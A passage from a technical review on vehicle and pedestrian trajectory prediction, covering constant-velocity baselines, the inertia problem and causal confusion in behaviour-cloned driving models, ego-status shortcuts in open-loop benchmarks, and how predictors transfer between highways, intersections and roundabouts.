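| Constant velocity | 1.605 | – | – |
| PECNet | 1.749 | 1.637 | 1.564 |
| SGNet | 1.845 | 1.390 | 1.297 |
| GATraj | 1.871 | 1.133 | 0.918 |
| MUSE-VAE | 2.587 | 1.909 | Too slow |

When judged on a single forecast, no network beat the constant-velocity model, although PECNet was only 9% worse and repeated runs of the same scene varied by 3 to 6%. PECNet and SGNet do not rate their forecasts, so Zabolotnii and colleagues had to pick one at random. Many pedestrians in Tartu were also standing still, which favours constant velocity.

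Differences in training probably explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. Snapshot was trained on Argoverse 2 and tested on other recordings from the same dataset. The networks in the Tartu test were trained on ETH and UCY or on the Stanford drone recordings, and never on the car's noisy tracks. MUSE-VAE, the only one that used a map, did worst. The Tartu test also qualifies the finding that a pedestrian's past is irrelevant. With five forecasts, SGNet's error fell from 2.194 m with two past positions to 1.390 m with eight, perhaps because a longer track helps to average out noise.

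### The comparison in 2025 and 2026

Many researchers still score a predictor by the best of its 20 forecasts. *Large Foundation Models for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses this measure and finds consistent progress from simple rules to neural networks and language models. *On Improving Multimodal Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction with CVAE* (2026) acknowledges that this scoring favours predictors with several forecasts but keeps it for comparability. Such predictors also have a practical use. *PRISA* (2026), a system that assesses collision risk at junctions, needs a range of possible paths, which a single constant-velocity forecast cannot supply.

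Results for single forecasts are mixed. *Unified Pedestrian Path Prediction Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a network whose ADE is within 0.06 m of the constant-velocity figures from Zhao and colleagues in four of the five scenes. In Hotel, however, the network's error is 0.61 m, compared with 0.32 m for constant velocity. The two sets of figures come from different studies, and a habit of direction is only one possible cause of the gap. Some tests would not reveal such a failure, because their training and test data match. For its main experiments, for example, *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) trains on 70% of each dataset and tests on the rest.

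The lowest single-forecast error comes from *Real-Time Human Trajectory Prediction from RGB-D for Mobile Robots Using Bi-Mamba* (2026), which reports an average ADE of 0.29 m on scenes absent from training. The two earlier comparisons reported 0.52 m for constant velocity, so the new figure would reverse their result if other researchers can reproduce it. The paper's comparison with other single-forecast models needs checking, because its figures for Social-STGCNN, an older network, match that network's best-of-20 results elsewhere. The paper's own forecasts closely match the paths of people who walk straight, but curve too gently when someone turns sharply.

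## Driving models that repeat their own past speed

Some learned models forecast the ego vehicle's own path over the next few seconds, and the vehicle then follows that forecast. Engineers usually train these driving models by behaviour cloning, which adjusts the parameters until the output matches what a recorded driver did. As with forecasts of other vehicles on a highway, training on recordings favours a forecast of unchanged speed. When a motion predictor wrongly forecasts that a waiting car will stay put, the car pulls away anyway, and the next forecast starts from its new speed. But a driving model that makes this mistake about the ego vehicle keeps it stationary, so the forecast comes true.

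### The inertia problem

Suppose a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light while her car records ten frames a second. The wait produces 300 frames, each paired with what she did next. She stayed where she was in the first 299 and pulled away in the last. A model that always predicts "same as now" is therefore wrong on only one frame, but a vehicle that followed it would never leave the light. A model that read the light correctly in 99% of frames would make about three errors, so it would score worse in training. It would pull away soon after the light changed, though it would also make a few false starts lasting a tenth of a second.

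In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) named this the inertia problem and measured it in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Their model received a camera image, the car's current speed and a navigation instruction such as "turn left". It needed the speed because a single image doesn't show how fast the car is going. But a stationary car in the training data nearly always stayed still, so the model could learn to apply no throttle at low speed.

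The training data came from 100 hours of recordings, at ten frames a second, of an automated driver with full knowledge of the simulated town. Codevilla and colleagues trained versions of the model on between 2 and 100 hours of these recordings, then had them drive set routes in the same town and in a new one. The table gives the percentage of routes that the vehicle completed and the percentage on which it ran out of time. Most of the other routes ended in collisions.

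| Test conditions | Completed, 10 h of data | Completed, 100 h | Out of time, 10 h | Out of time, 100 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training town and weather, empty roads | 97.3 | 96.3 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| New town, familiar weather, empty roads | 66.0 | 72.3 | 12.7 | 7.7 |
| New town and weather, empty roads | 90.7 | 55.3 | 4.0 | 42.0 |
| New town and weather, regular traffic | 56.7 | 42.7 | 6.0 | 28.0 |

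A vehicle can also run out of time by driving too slowly. Codevilla and colleagues therefore separately counted vehicles that stood still, with no throttle applied, for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The share of these vehicles also rose with the amount of training data. They attribute this to a lack of variety in the data, since more hours in the same town add many frames of waiting and ordinary driving but few new situations.

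More data did not always make things worse. In the new town with familiar weather, the model trained on 100 hours ran out of time less often. Perhaps the images in unfamiliar weather gave it so little useful information that the speed reading determined what it did. Chance in training also affects how a model fails. Of two models that differed only in their random seed, one tended to run into other vehicles in dense traffic, and the other tended to stop when there was no danger.

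As a remedy, Codevilla and colleagues trained the network to estimate the car's speed from the image as well as to drive. To estimate speed, the image-processing part of the network must learn to detect cues such as a clear road or the state of a traffic light, which can also guide the driving. With 10 hours of data, this raised the completion rate on empty roads in the new town and weather from 66% to 90%. In regular traffic, the rate rose only from 54% to 56%, and some vehicles still got stuck.

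### Causal confusion

The inertia problem is a case of causal confusion, in which a model bases its output on something that accompanies the driver's action in the recordings but doesn't cause it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A model whose camera image includes the dashboard can reach a low training error by braking whenever the light is on. On the road, the light comes on only after the model has braked, so the model fails to brake for a pedestrian. The same network trained with the dashboard masked would have to use the pedestrian instead.

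De Haan and colleagues tested whether extra information can do this kind of harm by adding the previous action to the input in two simple control tasks and three Atari games. In Pong, for instance, a small number on the screen showed the last move. The network that received this number had a lower error on held-out recordings than an identical network without it, but it scored worse when it played the game.

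They also cite an experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, in which Dequan Wang and colleagues compared a driving model with and without the car's past positions as input. The version with the history had a lower error on held-out recordings (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989), but when it drove, it needed more interventions (2.94 against 1.30) and had more collisions (6.49 against 3.38). The margins on the collision figures are wide (±5.72 and ±2.55), so the size of that difference is uncertain.

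Speed history can improve a model's results on recordings and worsen its driving in a closed loop, where the vehicle acts on the model's output, because the source of that history changes. In a recording, the car's past speed came from a person responding to lights and traffic, so it contains indirect information about them. If the car was slowing down, the driver probably had a reason. In a closed loop, the past speed comes from the model's own earlier outputs. If the model brakes for no reason, its next input shows a slowing car, which in the training data usually meant more braking. Testing on more recordings wouldn't reveal the problem, because a human driver produced the past speeds in those too.

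Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, looked for direct signs of such copying in six simulated robots. They trained a separate network to predict each robot's next action from its previous nine. In all six tasks, the imitator's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. For a one-legged hopping robot, the mean squared prediction error was 0.0086 for the expert and 0.0011 for the imitator. The more predictable an imitator was compared with its expert, the worse it tended to perform. One walking robot fell over because it kept its right knee extended. Some running robots never started to move from rest, like a car stuck at a green light.

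### Attempts to stop the copying

Removing the history prevents some of the copying, but a single camera image doesn't show how fast the vehicles ahead are moving. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to keep the useful part of the history. Wen and colleagues trained a second network to recover the previous action from the imitator's internal representation, and trained the imitator to prevent this. Because the previous action is usually a good guide to the next one, they also gave the second network the next action as an input. The imitator then had to remove only the information about the previous action that the next action doesn't provide. This improved performance in the robot tasks, but Wen and colleagues did not test it on driving.

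De Haan and colleagues trained one network with random subsets of its inputs hidden and told it which ones were missing. The network could therefore act like $2^n$ different models, one for each subset of its $n$ inputs. They then searched for the inputs that helped by letting the network perform the task with various subsets and comparing the scores. In the two control tasks, a few dozen attempts recovered most of the lost performance. Hiding inputs at random during training, without the search afterwards, helped less in these tasks and improved only one of the three Atari games. ChauffeurNet, an earlier driving model, used this simpler method on the ego vehicle's past motion. The search requires the model to act with unsuitable inputs, so for a vehicle it would have to run in a simulator. De Haan and colleagues had tried it only on these simpler tasks.

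They compared it with DAgger, a method in which an expert gives the right action for situations that the model itself gets into. A vehicle stuck at a green light for ten seconds would supply 100 frames in which the car is stationary and the right action is to go. Recordings of good drivers contain almost no such frames. DAgger's disadvantage is that it needs many answers from the expert, tens of thousands for the hopping robot.

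In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) vary a task's starting state, use the results to identify inputs that don't influence the expert, and mask those inputs. This avoids having to ask an expert. They tested the method on two simple control systems, CartPole and Reacher.

Wen and colleagues later developed another remedy, which gives more weight to the moments when the action changes. If the frame in which the driver pulls away counts 100 times, the error rate of "same as now" rises from 0.3% to 25% (100 of 399 weighted frames). *Aero-VPA* (2026), which concerns drones, tried both this method and randomly hiding past motion. It also reports that when its model no longer received its last speed command, the model relied on the measured speed instead. Removing one source of past motion may therefore achieve little if another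 remains.

### Matching camera-based systems without cameras

In 2023, two studies questioned whether camera-based driving models' good results on nuScenes came from their cameras. In the usual test, a model plans the ego vehicle's path for the next three seconds, and researchers measure how far that path is from the one the human driver took.

*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) introduced AD-MLP, a small network whose only input was 21 numbers describing the car's last four positions and headings, its velocity and acceleration, and an instruction to go left, right or straight on. AD-MLP's average error was 0.29 m, compared with 0.37 m for VAD-Base, a camera-based end-to-end model that also received the car's own motion, and 1.03 m for UniAD.

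Given only the past positions and headings, AD-MLP had an error of 0.97 m. Adding acceleration reduced the error to 0.49 m, velocity to 0.35 m and the instruction to 0.29 m. The instruction hinted at the answer, because "left" meant the recorded car would move more than 2 m to the left within three seconds. The camera-based models received the same kind of hint, so the hint doesn't explain why AD-MLP matched them.

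AD-MLP's planned paths led to a collision in 0.19% of samples, compared with 0.14% for VAD-Base, a difference of two or three samples out of 4,819. Zhai and colleagues nevertheless call their model an "impractical toy" that could not drive on a real road, and they take its low error as evidence that the test is flawed.

In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) objected to AD-MLP's use of past positions because a human driver had produced them and they could reveal the answer. Their version, Ego-MLP, used only the ego status (the car's current velocity, acceleration and turning) and the instruction. They also tested a rule that continues straight ahead at the current speed, and retrained UniAD and VAD with and without ego status. They added a measure of how often a planned path crossed the edge of the road.

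| Model | Average error | Collisions | Crossed road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead at current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD, without ego status | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD, with ego status | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, without ego status | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD, with ego status | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |

The camera-based models matched Ego-MLP on average error only when they also received ego status. Without it, both models had a larger error than the rule that continues straight ahead. Li and colleagues attribute this mainly to the data, because 73.9% of nuScenes is straight driving, where keeping the current speed and direction is usually enough for three seconds. On the road-edge measure, however, UniAD did better than Ego-MLP even without ego status.

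Li and colleagues then replaced VAD's camera images with blank ones. The model could no longer detect any objects, but its average error rose only from 0.37 m to 0.46 m. When they instead halved the speed reading, the error rose to 3.19 m, and when they set it to zero, to 6.16 m. The error grew in proportion to the change in speed, as one would expect from a model that mostly multiplies its current speed by time. A false speed reading would also mislead a sound planner, so the test with blank images is more informative. Blanking the images did have some effect, raising collisions from 0.33% to 0.54% and the share of paths crossing the road edge from 2.47% to 3.71%.

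An experiment with a simpler camera-based model shows that cameras and maps are useful in turns. Li and colleagues trained the model to recognise the road layout as well as plan a path. Its average error rose from 0.55 m to 0.96 m, but collisions in turns fell from 2.25% to 0.78%. Turns made up only about 13% of the test scenes, so the improvement did not show in the average. The road-edge measure can also mislead. With the speed reading at zero, VAD planned to stand almost still and crossed the road edge less often than before.

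### Accurate forecasts and poor driving on nuPlan

Unlike the nuScenes studies, *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) let the models drive. It compared their forecasts with their driving on nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of recorded traffic. nuPlan's open-loop score measures how closely an eight-second forecast matches the human driver's path. Its closed-loop scores measure collisions, progress, comfort and compliance with traffic rules over 15 seconds of simulated driving. In the reactive version, other vehicles respond to the model's vehicle using the Intelligent Driver Model, a car-following formula. In the non-reactive version, they repeat their recorded motion. All scores run from 0 to 100.

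| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, reactive | Closed loop, non-reactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 50 | 53 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 72 | 73 |
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 54 | 50 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 38 | 77 | 76 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 42 | 92 | 93 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules, learned corrections) | 84 | 92 | 93 |

PDM-Open, a small network built by Dauner and colleagues, made the most accurate forecasts using only the ego vehicle's motion and the centre line of the route, with no information about other vehicles. In one example, its small errors accumulated until the vehicle left the road. In the same scene, the Intelligent Driver Model drove safely but received a low open-loop score because it chose a different lane from the human driver. PlanCNN drove best among the learned planners, possibly because its input did not include the ego vehicle's motion.

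Without the centre line, adding two seconds of history to PDM-Open's current state raised its open-loop score from 69 to 72 but lowered its two closed-loop scores from 51 and 50 to 38 and 34, as would be expected from causal confusion. With the centre line, history made little difference. Keeping speed nearly constant had a similar effect on the rule-based planner, the Intelligent Driver Model. When Dauner and colleagues cut its maximum acceleration from 1 m/s² to 0.1 m/s², so that it would need 100 seconds to reach 10 m/s, its open-loop score rose from 38 to 48 while its reactive closed-loop score fell from 77 to 54.

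PDM-Closed, which drove best, generates 15 candidate paths from five target speeds and three positions across the lane. It simulates each for four seconds and picks the one that scores best on safety, progress and comfort. To check for collisions, it forecasts every other road user's motion with the constant-velocity model. Without these forecasts, its reactive score fell from 92 to 86, so even simple forecasts helped a planner that constantly updated them.

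PDM-Hybrid shows that a planner can score well on both the open-loop and closed-loop measures without the skill behind one improving the other. A learned network corrects PDM-Closed's path only beyond the first two seconds, but the simulated vehicle's controller uses only the first two seconds. The corrections therefore double the open-loop score without changing the driving. When Dauner and colleagues applied the corrections to the whole path, the open-loop score rose slightly further, to 87, but the reactive closed-loop score dropped to 58.

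These results don't show that rule-based planners drive better than neural networks in general. PDM-Closed never changes lanes, receives perfect information about its surroundings, and rates its candidate paths by criteria close to the benchmark's. Dauner and colleagues didn't test it in unfamiliar towns.

### Benchmarks and driving models since 2025

Harder recordings can make the usual displacement error more informative. *DriveE2E* (2025) uses more varied driving than nuScenes and tests models both on recordings and in simulation. Of its five models, AD-MLP had the largest displacement error and also drove worst in simulation, with a success rate of 1%. NAVSIM replaces displacement error with scores for safety and progress. Other researchers test models directly in simulation. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026), for example, uses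 two simulators, HUGSIM and AlpaSim.

Closed-loop tests can also give too much credit for constant speed. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) examined Bench2Drive, a benchmark that runs in CARLA. A program that ignored all sensors, drove at a constant 5 m/s and steered towards the next point on the route scored 48.57 on the Dev10 test set, within five points of UniAD and another widely cited model. The benchmark's standard controller also overrode the models' steering, on more than half of all frames in some scenarios, so part of UniAD's score came from the controller.

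Newer models still depend heavily on their own past motion. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) tested a driving model that produces written reasoning along with its plan. In 120 recorded clips, removing the ego vehicle's history changed the planned motion along the road about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. The ratio was about twelve in a second set of 120 clips with roadworks, crowds of pedestrians and unusual vehicles, where one would expect the cameras to matter more. The cameras had a much larger relative influence on steering. Any planner needs its current speed, so some of this dependence is legitimate. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) proposes measuring such dependence directly, because a low displacement error doesn't show whether a planner uses the scene.

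Some designers change how the model handles its own motion. AdaptiveAD, the model in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025), processes the scene and ego status separately before combining them. With a speed reading of zero, VAD's error rose by more than 800%, while AdaptiveAD's rose much less. The model in *DriveMA* (2026) first chooses a general action, such as "accelerate", and then plans a path to match. In three examples at green lights after a wait, it planned to pull away while another model, RAP, tended to stay put, but three chosen examples can't show how often either gets stuck. *VLG-Drive* (2026) retrained its model without the written list of past positions. The model still scored about 88 on NAVSIM's standard test, but it continued to receive images from three points in time and could infer its motion from them.

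The training method may matter more than the input. *DriveMLP* (2026) compared planners with and without ego status on nuPlan's non-reactive test. For a transformer network trained on recordings, adding ego status lowered the closed-loop score from 61.25 to 54.76. For a small network trained by reinforcement learning, in which the model drives in simulation and receives rewards for the results, adding it raised the score from 78.79 to 90.38. The rewards in such training reflect the consequences of the model's own speed, including standing still when it should go, so the model can learn not to stay slow just because it is already slow. The result comes from a single benchmark in which the other vehicles repeat their recorded motion whatever the ego vehicle does.

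## From highways and intersections to roundabouts

Some habits that a driving model learns, such as repeating its own past speed, can cause trouble on any road. Others work on one type of road and fail on another. Researchers look for this second kind by training a predictor on one road type and testing it on another without retraining. They also need a control, because errors usually rise at any site missing from the training data, even one of a familiar road type.

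### VectorNet at six sites

In *Generalizability Analysis of Graph-based Trajectory Predictor with Vectorized Representation*, Lu, Zhan and colleagues (2022) trained a separate version of a network called VectorNet on data from each of six sites and tested every version at all six. VectorNet represents lane markings, road edges and vehicle tracks as chains of short line segments and learns how they relate to each other.

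The recordings came from the INTERACTION dataset. Two sites were on the same Chinese expressway and shared a map, but one covered vehicles on an on-ramp and the other covered vehicles on the main carriageway. Two more were intersections without traffic lights in the United States, and the last two were roundabouts, one in the United States and one in Germany. Each version received one second of a vehicle's motion and forecast the next three seconds. A forecast counted as a miss if its final position was off by more than 1 m sideways or by more than a set limit along the road, which ranged from 1 to 2 m depending on the vehicle's speed. The table gives the miss rates in per cent.

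| Trained on | On-ramp | Main carriageway | Intersection 1 | Intersection 2 | US roundabout | German roundabout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-ramp | 5.9 | 37.0 | 89.0 | 60.3 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Main carriageway | 72.1 | 9.6 | 89.4 | 70.3 | 72.0 | 89.0 |
| Intersection 1 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 27.5 | 41.6 | 62.2 | 39.9 |
| Intersection 2 | 91.3 | 33.7 | 64.3 | 20.5 | 34.2 | 57.2 |
| US roundabout | 55.2 | 28.2 | 52.8 | 38.7 | 20.7 | 42.8 |
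| German roundabout | 84.3 | 56.5 | 75.2 | 37.8 | 36.7 | 45.5 |

The two expressway versions had an average miss rate of 8% at their own sites and 76% at the intersections and roundabouts. The intersection and roundabout versions averaged 63% on the expressways. Transfer between intersections and roundabouts was somewhat better. The roundabout versions missed 51% of vehicles at intersections, and the intersection versions missed 48% at roundabouts.

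The version trained at the US roundabout had the lowest average miss rate at the other five sites, 44%, and the version trained on the main carriageway had the highest, 79%. The amount of training data does not explain this ranking. Intersection 1 supplied the most examples, about 128,000, but the version trained there missed 60% of vehicles at the other sites.

The German roundabout supplied only about 11,000 training examples, which probably explains why two versions trained elsewhere did better there than the version trained on its own data. On the expressway's main carriageway, the version trained at the US roundabout also did better than the one trained on the same expressway's on-ramp.

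### What the network relied on

To find out which inputs mattered, Lu and colleagues used integrated gradients, a method that divides the accuracy of a forecast among its inputs. It starts from an uninformative input $x'$, with random noise in place of positions and speeds, and moves in $m$ small steps to the real input $x$. At each step, it measures how strongly the accuracy $F$ responds to input $i$:

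$$\text{IG}_i=(x_i-x_i')\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

Here $F$ is the negative mean squared error. If the accuracy barely depends on the lane markings at any step, the markings get a share near zero.

The researchers applied the method at Intersection 1 to the versions with the worst and best average miss rates:

| Trained on | Vehicle's own track | Other road users' tracks | Map |
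|---|---|---|---|
| Main carriageway | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| US roundabout | 58% | 26% | 16% |

Both versions relied mostly on the vehicle's own track, but the map's share was four times as large in the roundabout version. On an expressway, a vehicle's past motion usually shows where it will go, so a network can do well there with almost no use of the map. At Intersection 1, the expressway version missed 89% of vehicles and the roundabout version 53%. Two versions are too few to establish that use of the map caused the difference. Lu and colleagues also acknowledge that the method does not explain how a network gets from its inputs to a forecast.

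Individual cases show that giving weight to the map doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast. The expressway version gave fairly high weight to the stop lines at an intersection but could not use them, because its training data contained none. Other failures occurred without a change of road type. The German roundabout version, tested at its own site, relied so heavily on a vehicle's past track that it failed to forecast a left turn within the roundabout. The version trained at Intersection 1 ignored a road edge at Intersection 2, gave weight to an irrelevant vehicle instead, and forecast a path that left the lane.

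### A transformer without a map

*Predicting Vehicles Trajectories in Urban Scenarios with Transformer Networks and Augmented Information* (Quintanar, Fernández-Llorca and colleagues, 2021) used a transformer, the type of network behind language models. It forecast each vehicle's path from that vehicle's past positions alone, without a map or the tracks of other vehicles. A second version also used the vehicle's heading, which improved forecasts on the INTERACTION dataset when the model was trained on that dataset but seldom helped otherwise. The results below are for the version without heading, which predicted the next 4.8 seconds of motion from the previous 3.2 seconds.

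The researchers used INTERACTION and three German datasets filmed by drone: highD (motorways), rounD (three roundabouts) and inD (four urban intersections). When they trained on rounD's roundabouts and tested on inD's intersections, the average displacement error (ADE) was 3.27 m. Training on INTERACTION's intersections instead gave a higher error of 4.04 m. When they trained on inD and tested on rounD, the error was 5.87 m. Training on INTERACTION's roundabouts instead was little better, at 5.30 m.

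In one example, the network forecast that a vehicle would turn in the wrong direction. Quintanar and colleagues had trained that version on German roundabouts and tested it on new sites of the same road type, the roundabouts in INTERACTION. Without a map showing which way the road curved, the network could infer a turn only from the vehicle's track, which shows little until the driver starts to steer. In two other examples from the same test, it correctly forecast a straight path and came close on a moderately tight turn.

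### Two predictors that lost less

SCOUT (Carrasco, Fernández Llorca and Sotelo, 2021) also has no map, but it takes account of other road users within 20 m. The researchers tested its predictions 3.2 seconds ahead. On inD's intersections, the average displacement error (ADE) was 0.33 m after training on intersections and 0.54 m after training on roundabouts. On rounD's roundabouts, the ADE was 1.22 m after training on roundabouts and 1.38 m after training on intersections.

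The roundabout-trained version had the lower error after transfer (0.54 m against 1.38 m), mainly because the intersections were much easier to predict. Compared with training on the matching road type, its error rose by 64%, while the intersection-trained version's error rose by only 13%. That 13% is an average across roundabouts of different sizes. The intersection-trained version did better than the roundabout-trained one at the smaller roundabouts, where vehicles drove straighter paths, but worse at the larger ones.

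A model with access to the map transferred well in one direction. Lu, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Generalizable and Interpretable Motion Prediction*, built GNeVA, which first forecasts where a vehicle will be at the end of the horizon and then fills in the path. It describes the possible endpoints $g$ with several overlapping probability distributions:

$$p(g)=\sum_c \pi_c\,\mathcal{N}(g\mid\mu_c,\Lambda_c^{-1})$$

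Each $c$ stands for a possible intention, such as leaving at the next exit. The model gives it a probability $\pi_c$, an expected endpoint $\mu_c$ and a spread set by $\Lambda_c$. The expected endpoint depends on the map and the traffic, but the spread depends only on the traffic, to keep the network from learning chance links between a particular road layout and uncertainty.

Lu and colleagues trained GNeVA on INTERACTION's roundabouts, on its intersections, or on the whole dataset, and measured minADE, the average error of the best of six three-second forecasts. At intersections, the roundabout-trained and intersection-trained versions both had an error of 0.56 m. At roundabouts, the intersection-trained version's error was 0.61 m, 39% higher than the roundabout-trained version's 0.44 m. Lu and colleagues report an increase of only about 8% because they compare the 0.61 m with the same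 version's error at intersections, which is a different test. Training on the whole dataset reduced the error to 0.31 m at intersections and 0.32 m at roundabouts, so the additional data helped even on the road type each specialised version was trained on.

GNeVA's performance dropped less than VectorNet's. Its separation of endpoint and spread may not be the reason, because the main experiments don't include a version of GNeVA without it.

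### The results side by side

The next table groups the results by the road used for testing. "Matching data" means training recordings from the same sites or, for SCOUT and GNeVA, from the same road type in the same dataset. The VectorNet figures are averages over the relevant sites. Where a cell has two figures, each comes from a different training dataset.

| Predictor and measure | Tested on | Matching data | Other sites, same road type | Other road type |
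|---|---|---|---|---|
| VectorNet, miss rate | Expressway | 8% | 55% | 63% |
| | Intersections | 24% | 53% | 51% from roundabouts, 77% from expressway |
| | Roundabouts | 33% | 40% | 48% from intersections, 75% from expressway |
| Transformer, ADE | inD intersections | – | 3.5 m; 4.0 m | 3.3 m; 3.4 m |
| | rounD roundabouts | 1.9 m | 6.6 m; 5.3 m | 5.9 m |
| | INTERACTION intersections | 2.1 m | 2.9 m; 3.1 m | 3.0 m |
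| | INTERACTION roundabouts | 2.8 m | 4.4 m; 3.2 m | 5.0 m; 3.3 m |
| SCOUT, ADE | inD intersections | 0.33 m | – | 0.54 m |
| | rounD roundabouts | 1.22 m | – | 1.38 m |
| GNeVA, minADE | Intersections | 0.56 m | – | 0.56 m |
| | Roundabouts | 0.44 m | – | 0.61 m |

Figures are comparable only within a row, and even there the amount of training data varied. The transformer's errors cover 4.8 seconds, SCOUT's 3.2 and GNeVA's 3, and GNeVA had six attempts at each prediction. The table gives VectorNet's miss rates instead of its displacement errors because the study's formula for displacement takes the smallest error in a whole batch of cases, which produces values as low as 1 cm. The table omits the transformer's result on matching inD data (1.07 m) because, unlike the other results, it includes pedestrians and cyclists.

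### Site, country or road type

The predictors in these results may have failed because the site was new, whatever its road type. VectorNet's average miss rate was 22% at the training site, 49% at another site of the same type and 63% at a site of a different type. About two-thirds of the increase therefore occurred without a change of road type. The two expressway sites shared a map, yet the version trained on the main carriageway missed 72% of vehicles on the on-ramp.

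Moving VectorNet between roundabouts and intersections was about as hard as moving it between sites of the same type. It missed 46% of vehicles at a new site of the same type and 50% at a site of the other type. Among the three urban sites in the United States, where country could not affect the comparison, the miss rate was 53% between the two intersections and 47% between the roundabout and the intersections. With so few sites, these differences are too small to show that either kind of move was easier.

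The transformer's results also support the objection. At one rounD roundabout, its ADE was 6.6 m when it was trained on the other two roundabouts and 5.9 m when it was trained on intersections. The error was 1.9 m when the training data included recordings from all three roundabouts. At one unfamiliar inD intersection, the error was 7.67 m, compared with 1.46 m to 2.80 m at the other three. Quintanar and colleagues suggest that the training data contained hardly any intersections like it.

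SCOUT's accuracy fell less at an unfamiliar site. In a separate test with a 4.8-second prediction horizon, Carrasco and colleagues left one inD intersection out of the training data. The ADE at that intersection was 0.56 m, compared with 0.40 m when the training data included it.

Roundabouts can also differ from each other in ways that matter for prediction. *openDD* (Breuer, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2020) contains 84,774 tracks from footage of seven roundabouts. The average speed of cars ranged from 6.0 to 8.3 m/s across the roundabouts, and two had lanes that let drivers bypass the circle. In one of GNeVA's examples, the roundabout was much smaller than those in the training data, and the model predicted only the path to the nearest exit.

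The openDD dataset includes tests that could separate these effects. In the first, researchers train on recordings from six roundabouts and test on other recordings from the same six. In the second, they use the same training data but test on a seventh roundabout, so the difference between the two results measures the effect of a new site. The seventh has bypass lanes, as does only one of the six training roundabouts. A third test leaves that training roundabout out to measure the effect of an unfamiliar layout. Breuer and colleagues published the tests without results for any predictor. To measure the effect of road type, researchers would have to add a test that uses an equal amount of training data from intersections or highways.

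### Speed and curvature

Although the tests don't isolate the effect of road type, roundabouts differ from highways in several ways that could mislead a predictor, including what a car's speed suggests about its next move. A car travelling at 7 m/s on a highway is probably in a queue, and its driver will do much the same as the driver in front. At a roundabout entrance, a car at that speed may be about to stop or to pull out. A network trained only on highways would have learned to associate 7 m/s with queues.

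Forecasts that extend a vehicle's current motion in a straight line are less useful on curved roads. Suppose a car circles a roundabout at a constant 7 m/s on a path with a radius of 20 m. A straight-line forecast is off by 1.2 m after one second and by 10.7 m after three, entirely because the car changes direction. Researchers can test how a predictor responds to curvature by bending the road in a recorded scene.

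A vehicle on a roundabout can also leave at any of several exits. In *ROSA*, Schlamp, Gerner and colleagues (2026) measured how much knowing the driver's exit improves forecasts. They trained and tested a transformer that jointly forecasts all road users at a single openDD roundabout. The table gives its ADE and FDE.

| Input | 2 s ahead | 5 s ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Positions and type of road user | 1.54 m / 2.37 m | 5.08 m / 10.51 m |
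| With speed, acceleration and heading | 0.30 m / 0.46 m | 1.29 m / 2.99 m |
| With the driver's exit as well | 0.30 m / 0.46 m | 1.10 m / 2.36 m |

Knowing a vehicle's exit made no difference to predictions two seconds ahead but reduced the final error at five seconds by 21%. Schlamp and colleagues identified the exit from where each vehicle later went. A self-driving vehicle could know the exit in advance only if the other vehicle transmitted its route. Without that information, a predictor can make separate forecasts for several exits. Hasan, Paschalidis and colleagues (2021), in *Maneuver-based Anchor Trajectory Hypotheses at Roundabouts*, gave their network a set of typical paths for different manoeuvres. On rounD, its average RMSE was 28% lower than that of the best predictor they compared it with.

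### Right of way

A driver entering a roundabout normally has to give way, so her next move depends on whether she accepts the gap in front of an approaching car. The roundabout test in *TrajFlow* (2023) therefore requires forecasts for both the entering vehicle and the one it might cut off. Recordings from the main carriageway of an expressway contain little of this behaviour, and a network trained on them cannot learn how drivers behave at a stop line.

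Predicting whether a roundabout entrance will be clear is difficult even for a model trained at the same roundabout. Schlamp and colleagues tested how well their model predicted when circulating vehicles would occupy the areas in front of the entrances. Without information about exits, it identified 98% of occupied areas one second ahead but only 80% three seconds ahead. A vehicle relying on the three-second forecast would have expected a free entrance in the other 20% of cases. A displacement error of a few metres can be enough to cause this, as with gaps in merging traffic.

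### Where drivers slow down

Drivers on a motorway brake mostly because of the vehicles ahead, but drivers approaching a roundabout brake even when no other vehicle is near. Suppose a driver approaches at 50 km/h and brakes at 2 m/s² to enter at 7 m/s. She starts braking 36 m before the entrance and takes about 3.4 seconds to reach it. Her track up to that point doesn't show that she is about to brake. A constant-speed forecast made just as she starts braking would place her 12 m past the entrance when she actually reaches it. A predictor needs the map, or data from that roundabout, to forecast the braking before it starts.

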